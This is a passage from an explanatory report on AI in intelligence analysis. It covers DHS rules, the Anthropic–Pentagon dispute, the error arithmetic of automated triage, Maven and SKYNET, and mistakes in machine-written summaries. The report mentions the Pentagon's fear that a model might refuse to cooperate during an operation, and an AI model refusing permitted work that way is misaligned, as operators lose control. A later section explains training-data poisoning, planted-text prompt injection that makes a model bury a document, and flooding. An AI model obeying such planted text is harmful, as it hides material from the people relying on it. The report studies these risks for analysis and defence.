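The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published revised AI rules, which took effect in September and cover its intelligence staff, though it is unclear whether NSPM-11 prompted them. The rules still ban improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. But according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement or prohibition if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the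 Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objects that the officer can lift the ban with no expiry date and no notice to Congress. The rules also require human oversight when an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, for example on civil rights or privacy, but they might not require it for a model that only sorts messages.

Accountability also depends on staff who know the rules and have time to apply them. In October the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles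 for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts by February. Ten projects are too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage. Still, a general duty to test and monitor will achieve little if project teams don't know who will do it.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

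A contract can restrict what a model reads where the law does not. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to keep two such restrictions in its dealings with the Pentagon, including one that ruled out mass domestic surveillance. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, quote the company's position that such surveillance of Americans "constitutes a violation of fundamental rights".

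The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. A spokesman said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. On that view, the restriction on such surveillance was unnecessary, and a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military can carry out.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them from scattered sources into a detailed picture of a person's life. Mother Jones confirms that federal agencies may legally buy personal data from brokers without a warrant. Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Both sides could therefore oppose unlawful surveillance and still disagree about the restriction, because they disagreed about what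 the law allows.

After talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies on February 27 to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

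Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the appeals court accepted the Pentagon's fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. Neither ruling settles whether mass analysis of Americans' data would be lawful. But NSPM-11 now directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which military personnel depend. That would make it harder for any supplier to enforce similar restrictions.

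Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The same day, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic's products were "definitely" supply chain risks (reproduced in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He gave battlefield management and weapons development as examples of areas where restrictions were unacceptable, and did not mention surveillance.

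Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon could still use other companies' models. Harris and Cho report that by May 1 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems.

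## What automated triage misses

Whichever company supplies the model, an agency has to decide how far to trust it to choose what people read. That depends mostly on how many important items the model misses and whether anyone would find out.

### Ten million items a day

In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 calls were important. The share in a real agency's intake is probably far lower, so this example, also invented, uses a lower one. An agency collects 10 million items a day, of which 100 matter. Its software has 95 percent recall, so it flags 95 of them. It also flags 0.1 percent of the other items, or about 10,000.

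| | Items per day |
|---|---|
| Important and flagged | 95 |
| Important and never flagged | 5 |
| Unimportant but flagged | about 10,000 |
| Total flagged | about 10,095 |

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson argued that when almost nothing in a stream of network activity is hostile, even a very accurate intrusion detector produces mostly false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper on such detectors, cites measurements from a security operations centre, where analysts watch an organisation's networks for attacks. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 percent, or roughly 2 to 13, were true attacks. Nearly half of the alerts correctly matched activity the detector was designed to flag, but that activity turned out to have an ordinary business explanation.

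Suppose the agency's analysts have time to read 5,000 items a day. If they pick at random from the flagged items, they will find about 47 of the day's 100 important items, compared with one every 20 days if they pick at random from the whole stream.

But 48 important items are still waiting in the flagged pile when the analysts go home, compared with 5 that the software never flagged. The shortage of readers therefore leaves almost ten times as many important items unread as the software's misses do. Something similar happened to the US retailer Target in 2013, when its security software raised alerts about a huge theft of card data. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on automated triage, cites the case as an example of staff overwhelmed by irrelevant alerts.

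So recall on its own is a poor guide. If engineers raised it to 99 percent but doubled the false alarms, the software would flag about 20,100 items, and the analysts, unable to read them all, would find only 25 important ones. A stricter setting with 85 percent recall and a 0.04 percent false-alarm rate would flag about 4,085 items. The analysts could read all of those and find 85 important ones.

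Agencies may be moving toward less human checking. The journalist Katrina Manson reports that Maven Smart System could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media (2026). She adds that the ability to cross-check those targets is declining.

### What the example does for each camp

Supporters of machine-first processing can point out that analysts find 47 relevant items with it, against 0.05 without it. Their case for using it on material that nobody would otherwise open would hold even if the software were much worse. At 50 percent recall and the same rate of false alarms, the analysts would still find about 25.

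Real analysts choose what to read rather than reading at random. A linguist without the software would go to the general's private line, or to the railway office that handled the last shipment. If she and her colleagues chose lines on which 1 item in 100 mattered, their 5,000 items would yield 50 finds, slightly more than the 47 found with the software. Those lines would need a thousand times the average proportion of important items, which is plausible for one general's telephone but not for very many lines. Analysts with the software also choose what to read, starting with the highest scores, and they will find well over 47 if the scores are any good.

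The example also treats the 100 items as equally valuable. If software is worst at recognising unfamiliar items, the 5 it misses will tend to be unfamiliar ones, and a first sign of a new weapon may be worth more than the 95 it catches. This is the best argument for having analysts read the raw traffic, but it depends on analysts recognising unfamiliar threats better than software does, and the Israeli officers who dismissed Jericho Wall failed to recognise one.

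The third row matters most to people who want limits on machine reading. About 10,000 unimportant items a day is 3.65 million a year. Many would be messages between people of no intelligence interest, and better recall would not help those people.

### Why misses stay hidden

Linguists discover false alarms in the course of their work, but nobody hears the call that the software wrongly ranked at the bottom.

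Analysts can look for misses by reading some of the unflagged items. In the invented example, only one of these items in every 2 million is a miss, so an analyst who read 5,000 at random every day would find one about every 400 days. More selective sampling can find misses more often, but it takes some staff time.

Agencies discover a few misses through later events. If missiles appear at the border, investigators will search the archive and may find the call that should have warned them, but nobody will go looking for a missed call about a bribe that never became public. An agency's list of known misses will therefore overrepresent disasters, and a year with no known misses may mean only that the misses had no visible consequences.

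When important items are rare, there is also almost no reassurance in learning that a high percentage of the items the software dismissed were harmless. In the invented example, that figure would be 99.999 percent even if the software flagged nothing.

### How analysts' clicks can entrench a miss

Most triage software learns from what analysts do with the items it shows them. If they open an item, keep it and cite it, the next version ranks similar items higher. This works well for items that reach an analyst.

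If the transcription model handles one mountain dialect badly, calls in that dialect come out as near-nonsense, the ranking model gives them low scores, and no linguist opens them. When engineers retrain the ranking model, they treat unopened items as unimportant, because that is usually true. The new version is therefore trained on thousands of examples in which calls in the dialect are marked unimportant, and it ranks them even lower. Everyone involved has acted sensibly, and the precision figures may even have improved.

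Engineers can prevent triage software from learning from its own decisions if they expect the problem. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe software at the security company Sophos that predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert and closes it if the answer is almost certainly no. When they retrained the software, they left out every alert it had closed, which in one six-month set meant discarding 728,834 of 1.2 million alerts. They also had people decide on a sample of the alerts it was about to close, so that the next version could learn from those decisions.

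Turcotte and colleagues' precautions don't protect against mistakes by analysts. If a tired analyst marks a real attack as harmless, the software may close similar alerts within minutes, because it relies on how people have recently treated the same account or type of alert. Turcotte and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts and to decisions made by several people.

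Handwritten rules can also cause lasting misses. When a rule keeps producing false alarms, analysts often add an exception to it, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* found that these exceptions accumulate and persist. A company may replace the backup program an exception was written for and leave the exception in place for years. A ranking model that demotes an alert still leaves its low score on file, but an exception prevents the alert from being generated.

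### New launchers and new slang

A detector learns what the world looked like when its engineers collected the training data. If an army then welds cages over its launchers or buys a different type of truck, the detector may score them too low to report. Its accuracy on the old test images stays the same, so a manager who looks only at that test won't notice the misses.

Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, explains why intelligence agencies find it particularly hard to keep detection models up to date. She was NGA's director for analysis and wants machine-first detection to become the default, which makes her account of its weaknesses more credible. Models trained on static data risk "rapid obsolescence", she writes, as adversaries modify equipment and practise deception. Secrecy rules often keep developers from the images they need for retraining, and approval processes freeze a model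 at the approved version. The problem is worst for fine distinctions. An analyst may need to know only that an object is a tank, but someone choosing targets may have to tell a T-72 from a T-90, and few labelled images make that distinction. NGA has planned a labelling programme worth more than $700 million, which suggests that automated detection requires a lot of manual work.

Language changes faster than tanks do. If the two officers stop calling the missile "the furniture" and start calling it "the guests", a keyword filter will immediately stop flagging their calls. A modern language model should do better, because it may detect that the word doesn't fit its context, for example when the officers say the guests need a railway crane. The model has less information to use if the call lasts nine seconds, or if the new word comes from a song released last month.

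Software can also be designed to recognise that an item is unfamiliar and hand it to a person. Turcotte and colleagues compared their system with an older one, DeepCase, on data from simulated attacks. DeepCase left about 8,600 of 127,000 alerts unscored because they didn't resemble anything it had learned well, and three-quarters of those turned out to be malicious. Its recall was 93 percent if the unscored alerts are left out, but 67 percent if they count as misses. An agency buying such a system would want to know which way the vendor calculated recall, and to keep enough people to review the unscored alerts.

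### Losses multiply along the chain

The 95 percent in the invented example applies to a single stage, and a call usually passes through several. Suppose transcription, translation and ranking each preserve what matters in 95 percent of the important calls they receive. Of every 100 important calls, 95 remain usable after transcription, about 90 after translation and about 86 after ranking. With five such stages the number falls to 77, so the agency would lose nearly a quarter of its important calls even though every contractor could truthfully report 95 percent.

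This arithmetic assumes that the stages fail independently. If a bad phone line causes both the transcription and the ranking to fail, both stages miss the same calls and the total loss is smaller. An agency can learn the real figure only by tracking items it knows are important through the whole chain.

Separate routes to the same fact have the opposite effect. The missile shipment may show up in both a phone call and a photograph. If each chain catches 86 percent of such shipments and their failures are unrelated, both will miss only about 2 percent. This is a strong argument for automating more sources, unless an adversary can evade both at once, for example by moving the missiles at night and not using the phone.

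### What anyone has measured for Maven

Most public claims about NGA Maven are about quantity. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports Whitworth's statement that computer vision had helped analysts sort through 40 percent more imagery in a year. Analysts could have achieved that increase even if the detector missed a great deal.

NGA's claim that its models match or beat people on accuracy may be true, but it is hard to use without knowing which people NGA tested, how long they had for each image, and whether the images included snow, camouflage and unfamiliar vehicles. NGA has started a pilot to accredit computer vision models against a common standard for robustness and reliability. The pilot's results could answer some of these questions, but none appear to be public.

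The only widely quoted comparison of soldiers and Maven is from 2024. According to Bloomberg's figures, which The Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* repeats, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. In snow, Maven's figure fell to 30 percent. These numbers are out of date, since NGA has retrained its models repeatedly and computer vision has improved. They also leave out false alarms, and Maven's failures could include cases where it found a tank but called it a truck, which would still have brought the image to an analyst.

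The drop in snow is more instructive than the averages, because a commander who relied on the 60 percent figure would have had no warning of it. NGA's answer is to keep many models, which Whitworth said in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* "can be tailored to different situations". A model trained on snow should do better in snow, but someone has to switch to it. He also warned that a detection is of little use without a precise location, which a count of correct identifications doesn't measure.

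A detector can also identify an object correctly but be wrong about its importance. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 US raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people watching the surveillance feeds had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, said he and his friends were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. Two of the friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

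Maven would get a perfect score for that night on a test of vehicle detection, because it found a real vehicle that people had missed, as its supporters promise it will. Shabibi argues that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate. The publicly available figures support this, but they don't show that Maven made targeting less accurate either.

### SKYNET and its seven couriers

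The NSA's own error rates for one automated search are public because Edward Snowden leaked them. *SKYNET Courier Detection via Machine Learning*, a set of NSA slides from about 2012, describes the search, which looked for al-Qaeda couriers among some 55 million mobile phones in Pakistan. The software analyzed records of how and where people used their phones, on the theory that couriers travel and call in similar ways.

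The NSA knew of seven couriers' phones. Its analysts set one aside, trained a model to tell the other six from the phones of ordinary Pakistanis, and checked whether it picked out the seventh. They repeated this for each of the seven and measured false alarms on 100,000 phones chosen at random, assuming that none belonged to a courier. When they let the model miss half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the random phones. They added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 percent.

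Both rates would produce thousands of false matches across 55 million phones. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* puts the number at about 99,000 for the 0.18 percent rate. The lower rate gives about 4,400. If Pakistan had 100 such couriers, a hypothetical number, the better model would flag roughly 4,450 phones, 50 of them belonging to couriers, so about 1 flag in 90 would be right.

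The miss rate is the less reliable of the two numbers. Seven couriers are too few to distinguish a model that finds a third of them from one that finds two-thirds. Holding back each courier in turn was sensible, but it couldn't make up for having so few. These were also couriers the NSA already knew about, and a more careful courier might use his phone quite differently. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that the data scientist Patrick Ball called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of how it trained the model.

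As a check, the analysts looked at the 500 phones that the better model ranked highest and found that the agency was already monitoring 21 of them, far more than chance would produce. The owners of the other 479 could have been undiscovered couriers or innocent people, such as lorry drivers.

Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reports that the system apparently flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who often travelled to conflict areas for his reporting. A journalist who interviews militants makes some of the same journeys as their couriers, and even a better algorithm using the same phone records might not be able to tell them apart. An analyst could do so by looking up Zaidan's name. The slides describe the findings as preliminary, and they don't show that anyone acted on a score alone, although Privacy International's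 headline implies that someone did.

### The best numbers come from computer security

Companies that defend computer networks face the same problem as intelligence agencies, with too many alerts and few real attacks, and they publish more. The Sophos system ran live for six months and closed 61 percent of about 3.1 million alerts before an analyst saw them. Turcotte and colleagues estimate that it missed 1.36 percent of the alerts that deserved investigation, or less than one wrongly closed alert per client per week.

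This is a much better test than most, because people examined a sample of the alerts the software was about to close. The sample covered every category of alert, including rare ones. In all but two cases, the attack behind a missed alert also set off other alerts, which the software forwarded. Both exceptions came from analysts' labelling mistakes.

The result also depended on a cautious threshold. With the ordinary cut-off of 0.5, the same kind of model had a recall of only 78 percent on past alerts. To bring the misses down to 1.5 percent, the engineers had to let it close only 34 percent of the alerts in that set, which already excluded those closed by the live system. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual aim as suppressing at least a chosen share of alerts while losing as few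 malicious ones as possible. An intelligence agency could instead fix the share of misses it will tolerate and hire as many readers as that requires. Publicity tends to emphasise how many alerts a system removes over how many malicious ones it misses. *Carbon Filter* (2025) reports a system that removes upwards of 82 percent of false alerts, but deleting enough alerts at random would achieve the same figure, because it does not count the malicious alerts lost.

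The 1.36 percent figure should not be applied to intercepted calls. Analysts investigated about 13 percent of the alerts in the Sophos data, more than 10,000 times the base rate in the invented example, because earlier filters had already removed duplicates and obvious noise. Sophos also has customers who complain when it gets something wrong, whereas nobody tells the NSA when it has overlooked a missile. And a network intruder tends to set off several alarms, while the two officers may mention the railway yard only once.

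Newer results are less encouraging. *CT0* (2026) tested a model built for security data on almost 1.6 million alerts, which its developers combined into about 47,000 groups. An analyst who reviewed the top quarter of the model's ranking would have seen 6 percent of the groups linked to attacks. Choosing a quarter of the groups at random should have found about 25 percent, and ranking them by number of alerts found 42 percent. The measure is somewhat harsh, since one alert may be enough to reveal an attack. A general-purpose language model in the same test kept under 6 percent of the groups, but these included some from 21 of the 48 attack stages.

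Turcotte and colleagues had used data from the same collection of simulated attacks, and their Sophos model missed only 9 percent of malicious alerts while removing 95 percent of all alerts. The two tests counted different units, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. The most likely explanation is the information each model received. The *CT0* model received little beyond the type of alert and a rough count. The Sophos model also received analysts' judgements of similar alerts, which in this simulation could be as little as a minute old. Even a crude rule that used only those past judgements missed 12 percent.

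If that explanation is right, the best automated triage depends on people continuing to make decisions about the same material. An agency that took its linguists off raw traffic would lose those decisions.

### When someone wants the software to fail

All of these tests involve misses that happen by accident. An adversary who knows that software reads everything first can try to cause them.

*Decoys* are the oldest method. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies put dummy landing craft in English harbours and invented an army group to suggest an attack near Calais, and German intelligence believed the army group was real. A detector that has learned the outline of a launcher will flag a good imitation, and it may be easier to fool than a person, who might notice that the launcher never leaves tracks. A decoy also diverts attention from the real launcher.

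*Tainted training data* does its damage earlier, while the model is learning. A model trained on misleading examples planted by an adversary may behave normally in every test and fail only in circumstances the adversary has chosen. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to give both small and fairly large language models a hidden flaw. The flaw only made them produce gibberish, which is much simpler than making a model overlook a trainload of missiles. For triage that learns from analysts' decisions, Turcotte and colleagues consider the risk low, because an attacker would have to keep producing activity that also deceived the analysts. They expect a sophisticated attacker to avoid triggering the alert at all. Their argument is reasonable for a company's network, though they did not test it,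 but a foreign intelligence service might be patient enough to keep up harmless-looking activity for a year.

Language models have a weakness that keyword filters lacked. A model receives its operator's instructions and the document as one stream of text, so *planted text* in the document can act like an instruction, for example by leading the model to rate the document as unimportant. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully eliminate this problem. It is especially awkward for triage because, if the planted text misleads the model, the document is ranked so low that no one will read it and discover the planted text.

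*Flooding* needs no special knowledge of the model. If an adversary generates enough suspicious-looking traffic to add 10,000 flags a day in the invented example, the analysts will find about 24 important items in their 5,000 readings instead of 47. The software's recall is still 95 percent, so a manager watching that number would see nothing wrong. *RADAMS* (2021) calls this an informational denial-of-service attack and proposes choosing which alerts to show according to how much the operator can take in. This defence is sensible, but it deliberately leaves some alerts unseen.

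### What supporters reply

People are easy to fool too. The dummy landing craft fooled human photo interpreters, and a tired linguist will miss things, so a fair test has to compare the software with real analysts under a real workload. But human errors vary from person to person. When thousands of users depend on one model, a trick that fools it may affect all of them at the same time.

Pierson responds that agencies should buy systems they can retrain continuously, test them on difficult and negative examples, and check each detection across different sensors, because a plywood launcher may look right in a photograph and wrong in an infrared image. These measures would deal with much of what has gone wrong, but agencies would have to carry them out, and she describes a bureaucracy that stops updating models once it approves them.

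Supporters can also point out that agencies can search stored traffic again. If analysts learn in June that "the guests" means missiles, a new model can recover the calls that the old one has missed since January. This largely answers the worry about slang for questions that aren't urgent, such as how long a weapons programme has been under way. But a search in June is too late for a shipment that reached the border in March.

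### The measurement that nobody has published

The dispute over recall is about how many of the important items from a past month analysts found with the software, compared with how many equally good analysts would have found in the same hours by choosing for themselves what to read.

An agency could run an experiment comparing automated triage with another method. It would need a set of important items found independently of both methods. Items cited in finished reports would not be suitable, because reports cite only material that someone has read. The people who decide which items are important should not see the software's scores. The results should cover the whole chain, from the recording to the analyst's screen, and give separate figures for rare dialects, new equipment and attempts at deception, because an overall average would hide them.

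If the analysts with software found more in all of those categories, training would be almost the only reason left to reserve any raw traffic for human readers. If the analysts without software did better on particular lines, the agency should leave those lines to them and automate the others. People who regard the scan itself as the intrusion would still object if the software did well, and a poor result would strengthen their case, because a government that asks a court to let it scan 10 million messages a day ought to be able to show how many of the 100 it finds.

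## Errors in machine-written summaries and reports

After software selects the relevant items, a language model can turn them into a report. If the report is sent without human review, as the CIA's autonomous one may have been, an official will be relying on sentences whose sources no person has opened. The risk depends on how often models misreport their sources and whether readers could notice the errors.

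### Five ways to misreport two sentences

Suppose a local news site publishes this: "A railway worker said that a train possibly carrying missiles reached the yard on Thursday. He did not see inside the wagons." A model that summarises it along with other articles could make any of these errors.

| Error | Sentence in the machine's report | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated statement | "Soldiers guarded the train." | No source mentions soldiers |
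| Omitted caveat | "A railway worker said that a train possibly carrying missiles reached the yard on Thursday." | The reader doesn't learn that he never saw the cargo |
| Strengthened wording | "A train probably carrying missiles reached the yard." | "Possibly" has become "probably" |
| Unsupported citation | "The missiles came from the northern arsenal", with a link to an article about the yard | The article exists but doesn't mention an arsenal |
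| One report counted as several | "Six outlets independently reported the train." | Five of them copied the first |

Models invent details because they build text from fragments that are likely to come next. Trains carrying missiles usually have guards, for example, so a model summarizing reports about such a train may add soldiers that no source mentions. Omissions are harder to blame on the software, because every summary leaves something out and readers can disagree about whether a particular remark is a vital caveat.

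The model changed "possibly" to "probably", which added a numerical estimate that the railway worker didn't give. Under Directive 203, "probable" means the same as "likely", a chance of 55 to 80 percent, while "possible" isn't on the scale.

Counting one report as several may be the most damaging error. Suppose the odds that the train carried missiles start even, and each independent report doubles them. One report gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67 percent. Six give 64 to 1, or 98 percent, so if five editors copy one man's remark and each copy is counted as independent, the claim goes from "likely" to "almost certain". This danger predates AI. Before the Iraq war, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from a single Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who had made up his account of mobile biological weapons laboratories. A program that counted reports rather than informants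 would have rated the evidence as overwhelming.

### How retrieval works and what it leaves

A model that answers from memory has only what it learned in training, which may be a year old and which it can't reliably cite. Retrieval, the method that picked 20 passages out of 40,000 in the earlier example, gives the model documents to work from. The software finds the closest passages, often a few hundred words each, and some systems use another model to put them in a better order. The language model then receives the passages with an instruction to answer only from them and to cite them. In some systems, a model finally checks each claim against the cited passage and rewrites claims that fail.

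Retrieval helps most with fabrication. A model given the article has less need to guess, and a reader can open the article and see that it doesn't mention soldiers. Retrieval can also replace a model's outdated information if the search finds recent documents.

Caveats are harder to preserve. If the software cuts the article between the worker's claim and his admission, and only the claim resembles the question, the model never receives the admission. Retrieval also can't stop the model from changing "possibly" to "probably", because that happens during writing. And since the model usually generates the citation along with the sentence, a working link proves only that the document exists. The final check may catch some of these errors, but the checking model can also misread a passage.

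Five copies of one story match the question about equally well, so they may fill five of the 20 places and even push out an article in which the stationmaster denies everything. Software can easily remove word-for-word copies, but it may not recognise a rewrite in another language under a new headline.

### One measured error rate in 74 studies

A July 2026 review of 74 studies, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues), found that more than twenty named invented content as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system produced it.

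That system combined Claude 3.7 Sonnet with retrieval from a purpose-built collection. Its rate of invented content was 4 percent, its factual accuracy 92 percent and its citation accuracy 96 percent. If the first two figures count the same things, about half of its inaccuracies were other kinds of error, such as misreadings. It also failed to complete 11 percent of its tasks. Palmieri and colleagues treat the 4 percent as a result under favourable conditions, because the data was private and much tidier than an agency's intake. Newer models may do better on the same data.

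Even a low rate of invention makes a false statement likely in a long report. If 4 percent of statements were invented, independently of one another, a report with 30 statements would have a 71 percent chance of containing at least one invented statement.

Retrieval also depends on the quality of the documents it searches. The review describes an experiment in which researchers used GPT-2, a primitive model by current standards, to write fake reports about computer attacks. Ten professional threat hunters judged the fakes genuine about as often as real reports. A retrieval system that found such a fake could summarise it accurately, cite it correctly and still mislead its reader. According to the review, researchers have tested autonomous search and writing systems only under benign conditions, and planted text that acts as an instruction would be a further problem.

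Studies of collection and analysis greatly outnumber those of verification, reporting and decision support. Most of this research would therefore not reveal whether a tool that sped up reports also improved decisions. Palmieri and colleagues conclude that models should collect and sort information while analysts verify it and write the reports. That division is sensible given how few measurements exist, but the lack of measurements doesn't show that machine-written reports are worse than human ones.

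### CyberThreat-Eval

The choice of test can reverse the result. According to the same review, GPT-4o scored 91 percent on one set of multiple-choice questions about computer security, while human experts averaged 72 percent. But analysts trying to identify an attacker aren't given a list of answers to choose from.

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a more realistic test based on the daily work of threat analysts at a large technology company. These analysts choose which articles about attacks deserve attention, search for more material, and draft a report. The test covered all three stages and four models: GPT-4o, o3-mini, and versions of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini with extra training on security data.

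| Stage | Task | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Accept or reject 488 articles | Recall of 91 to 100 percent, precision of 27 to 40 percent |
| Deep search | Find further material, starting from 55 articles | 0.2 to 3.5 useful new pages per article |
| Drafting | Extract technical traces, such as malicious web addresses | 69 to 88 percent of extracted traces were correct |
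| Drafting | Identify the attackers' techniques | 18 to 35 percent of the answers were correct, and the models found 14 to 23 percent of the techniques that experts had listed |

The models were better at copying facts than at interpreting behaviour. Identifying a technique means working out what an attacker was trying to do, and experts would probably disagree about some of those labels too. Such disagreement might explain part of the poor score, but hardly most of it.

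Some of the errors were plausible enough to waste a defender's time. One model found a commit ID, a string of characters that identifies a version of a program's code, and reported it as the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. The two look alike. A defender who trusted the report would have searched her network for a file that didn't exist.

The models also wrote passages about who was behind each attack and how it had happened, which GPT-4o graded from 1 to 5. o3-mini's descriptions of attackers averaged 4.8 for clarity, 3.7 for accuracy and 3.0 for attribution to sources, so clear writing did not indicate good sourcing. o3-mini was more accurate about how attacks happened, averaging 4.6. GPT-4o was also one of the models being tested, which is a reason for caution about its grades, although experts agreed with more than 95 percent of its judgements after two rounds of adjustment. The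 published grades for o3-mini's and the retrained GPT-4o's descriptions of attackers are also almost identical to the third decimal place, possibly because of a copying error.

Chen and colleagues then added checks against outside databases and feedback from analysts. They claim a gain of 26 percentage points in the precision of technical traces, but their detailed results show gains of only about 2 to 5 points. The system did help in other ways, such as finding that many MikroTik routers had shipped with a built-in administrator account and a blank password, which attackers had exploited. A human analyst had read several articles on the subject without bringing out that fact.

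GPT-4o was released in 2024 and o3-mini in January 2025. The best models of late 2026 would probably do better on the same test, but their results do not appear to be public.

### The broadcasters' test and its successors

Tests of news answers cover more general subjects and newer models. One of the largest is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, conducted with the BBC. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In May and June 2025, they asked each assistant 30 common questions, such as how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar. They graded 2,709 answers.

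The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, followed by accuracy problems at 20 percent and missing context at 14 percent. Gemini, then running on the 2.5 Flash model, had serious sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 15 to 24 percent for the other three. Accuracy problems were about equally common in all four, at 18 to 22 percent.

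Several of the invented errors about the train resemble real ones described in the full report. Perplexity attributed quotations about a refuse workers' strike to a trade union and Birmingham City Council, but the BBC could not find the quotations anywhere. Copilot presented a Czech politician's opinion of NATO as fact. ChatGPT listed figures for China's exports, most of which did not appear in the two sources it cited. Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, called such references "ceremonial citations".

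Retrieval also led to missing information being treated as evidence that something did not happen, an error that would be serious in intelligence work. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. Similarly, a model that finds no mention of missiles in 20 retrieved passages might report that no missiles moved.

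The test had weaknesses. The journalists judged how products treated their own employers' work, and one of the broadcasters, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Each question also asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have encouraged Gemini to name that broadcaster without consulting its material. The EBU and BBC also found that the share of answers to the BBC's own questions with a significant problem fell from 51 percent to 37 percent in about six months, even though the earlier round had used paid versions of some assistants.

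Results from 2026 suggest the problem has persisted, though the tests are too different to show a trend. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covers 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, which repeated false claims more than 28 percent of the time in January. The test used ten falsehoods already spreading online, so the rate would be lower for ordinary questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a larger test, in which the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Across all subjects the figure was about 30 percent, according to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*. AI judges graded the answers and agreed with a panel of experts 86 percent of the time, so some of the reported errors may be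 grading mistakes.

From mid-July 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, says the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately but also gave outdated figures and left out caveats. Some, for example, presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news account of the results, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

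One of Gemini's mistakes would be hard to catch by checking sources. Gemini was asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from 14,526, the total up to August 1, and got 12,210. Both inputs and the subtraction were right, but the total included arrivals on August 1, so the answer covered one day too many.

These chatbots all search the open web, whereas an agency can restrict its software to documents it has vetted. That should keep out a good deal of unreliable material, but it also excludes some useful material, such as published fact-checks. In a separate trial that began in February, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months by several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. It also found that some chatbots gave correct answers once its own fact-checks were online. When an agency is the first to see something,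 there is no published correction for its software to retrieve.

### When a model gives a probability

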